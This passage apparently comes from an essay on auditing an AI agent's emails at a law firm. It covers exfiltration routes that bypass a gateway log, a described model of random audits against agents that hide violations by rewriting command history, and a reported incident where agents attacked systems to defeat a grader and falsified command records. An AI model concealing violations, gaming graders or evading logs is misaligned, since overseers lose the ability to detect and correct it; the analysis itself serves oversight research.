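The same-records argument, applied strictly, would then make almost every claim undecidable. If the gateway sometimes misses an email, the records look the same whether it missed an unapproved email or there was none. Financial auditors face the same problem and settle for reasonable confidence instead of proof. Zhao and colleagues say their verdicts aren't opinions of that kind, and they leave out sampling and the question of how large an error must be to matter. An auditor who reports "supported" should therefore also state which systems the verdict relies on and how they were tested.

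The gateway's accuracy is fairly easy to test. The auditor can send a few hundred emails with known attachments through the gateway and check that each appears in its log with the right hash. The auditor can also compare a sample of the log with what outside counsel's mail server received.

Finding ways around the gateway is harder. The agent might upload the file to a sharing site, use a personal webmail account in a browser, or send a link instead of an attachment. None of these would appear in the gateway's log as an email with an attachment, and some fall outside the March claim. The auditor can check whether the firm's network blocks other mail servers and file-sharing sites, and can try to get a file out by other routes. This may show that the known routes are closed, but no test can rule out a route that nobody thought of. So Zhao and colleagues present their three requirements as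 necessary but don't claim they are enough.

### Random audits of an agent that can hide evidence

Software can match every email with a grant, but people can't read every file that an agent sends, so they have to choose which runs to examine. An agent that expects an audit may behave better, or it may hide what it did. Gans and Holden use an economic model to analyze the choice of runs in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

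In the model, an agent chooses between an authorized action and an unauthorized one. If it takes the unauthorized one, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding this, for example by rewriting its command history. The provider that trains the agent commits to choosing at random among ways of evaluating the agent. The provider also writes the agent's training objective, and so sets the penalty for misconduct. The agent knows the odds of an audit and chooses whatever scores best under its objective.

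A simplified version of the condition for deterrence is:

p ≥ (g − k) / (d · S)

Here *p* is the probability of an audit, *g* is what the agent gains from the violation, *k* is what the agent loses by concealing it, *d* is the chance that an audit still finds evidence after concealment, and *S* is the penalty. The condition must hold for every method of concealment the agent could use.

Suppose the gain is 10, the penalty is 1,000, and concealment halves the chance of detection at no loss to the agent. Auditing one run in 50 is then enough, because 10 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.02. If the worst penalty is losing the task's reward of 10, the required audit probability is 2, which is impossible. If the agent can erase all the evidence at a loss of 3, *d* is 0 and the violation still brings a net gain of 7, so neither constant audits nor an enormous penalty will deter it. If erasing the evidence means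 a loss of 12, the agent has no reason to do it.

Gans and Holden's main result is that rare random audits deter every type of agent in the model if evidence of the violation survives attempts to conceal it, the agent can't find out in advance whether it will be audited, and the provider can make the penalty as large as necessary. When agents can erase evidence easily, the provider has to make concealment harder or violations less rewarding, for example by giving an agent some credit for stopping when it can't solve a task.

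The model also predicts that stricter audits lead the agents that still misbehave to hide it better, so the chance of catching one of them can fall as audits become more frequent. An auditor who finds fewer violations after a firm increases its checks can't conclude from this alone that fewer occurred.

Gans and Holden apply the model to the Hugging Face incident. Many of the agents already had the answers they were supposed to find, but they expected a check on how they had got them. Although OpenAI's grader performed no such check, they kept attacking other systems to learn about it and defeat it. Some worked out how to make a record of commands show actions they hadn't taken, but the evidence of the main violation survived. An agent could lose only credit for the task, and stopping earned nothing, so an unauthorized attempt was never worse than giving up. Gans and Holden conclude that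 the penalty was too small and that OpenAI had decided in advance how the grader would work, which made the grader worth investigating.

This fits the events well, but the model was partly a response to them, so the fit isn't an independent test. The most doubtful assumption is that an agent will act on a penalty as a calculating person would. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty may not change how an agent ranks its actions. A very large but rare penalty might also appear too few times in training for an agent to learn much from it.

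The law firm doesn't train its agent, so it can't set the penalty. It can keep evidence where the agent can't reach it and randomly select runs for review after the month has ended, so the agent can't learn in advance which ones will be reviewed. But random reviews provide weak support for a claim about every email. If one of 400 emails broke the rule and a reviewer reads 50 at random, the chance of finding it is only 12.5%.

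### What no record settles

A grant shows that someone using Alvarez's account approved a particular file for a particular address, but not that Alvarez understood what the file contained. The firm can test for understanding when it asks for approval, but an auditor can't determine from the log six months later whether Alvarez understood.

The auditor also can't determine intentions. Alvarez may have wanted the press to have the file in state C or may have clicked "confirm" out of habit, or the agent may have clicked the button itself. The email violated P-7 in all three cases, so the verdict doesn't establish which one happened, though legal responsibility could depend on it. The agent's reasoning might offer a clue, but it may not reflect why the agent acted as it did.

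The method by Nian and colleagues does not cover rules that depend on meaning, such as "the summary must not reveal our strategy". The auditor can obtain the exact summary, with a hash that proves it is the right file, but two experienced lawyers may still disagree about what it reveals. A model could read all 400 attachments and give an opinion on each, but that would add another opinion without settling the disagreement. The firm could also adopt a related rule that software can check, such as a ban on using any file in the folder marked "strategy". An auditor could check that rule from the log, but a summary that followed it might still reveal the strategy.
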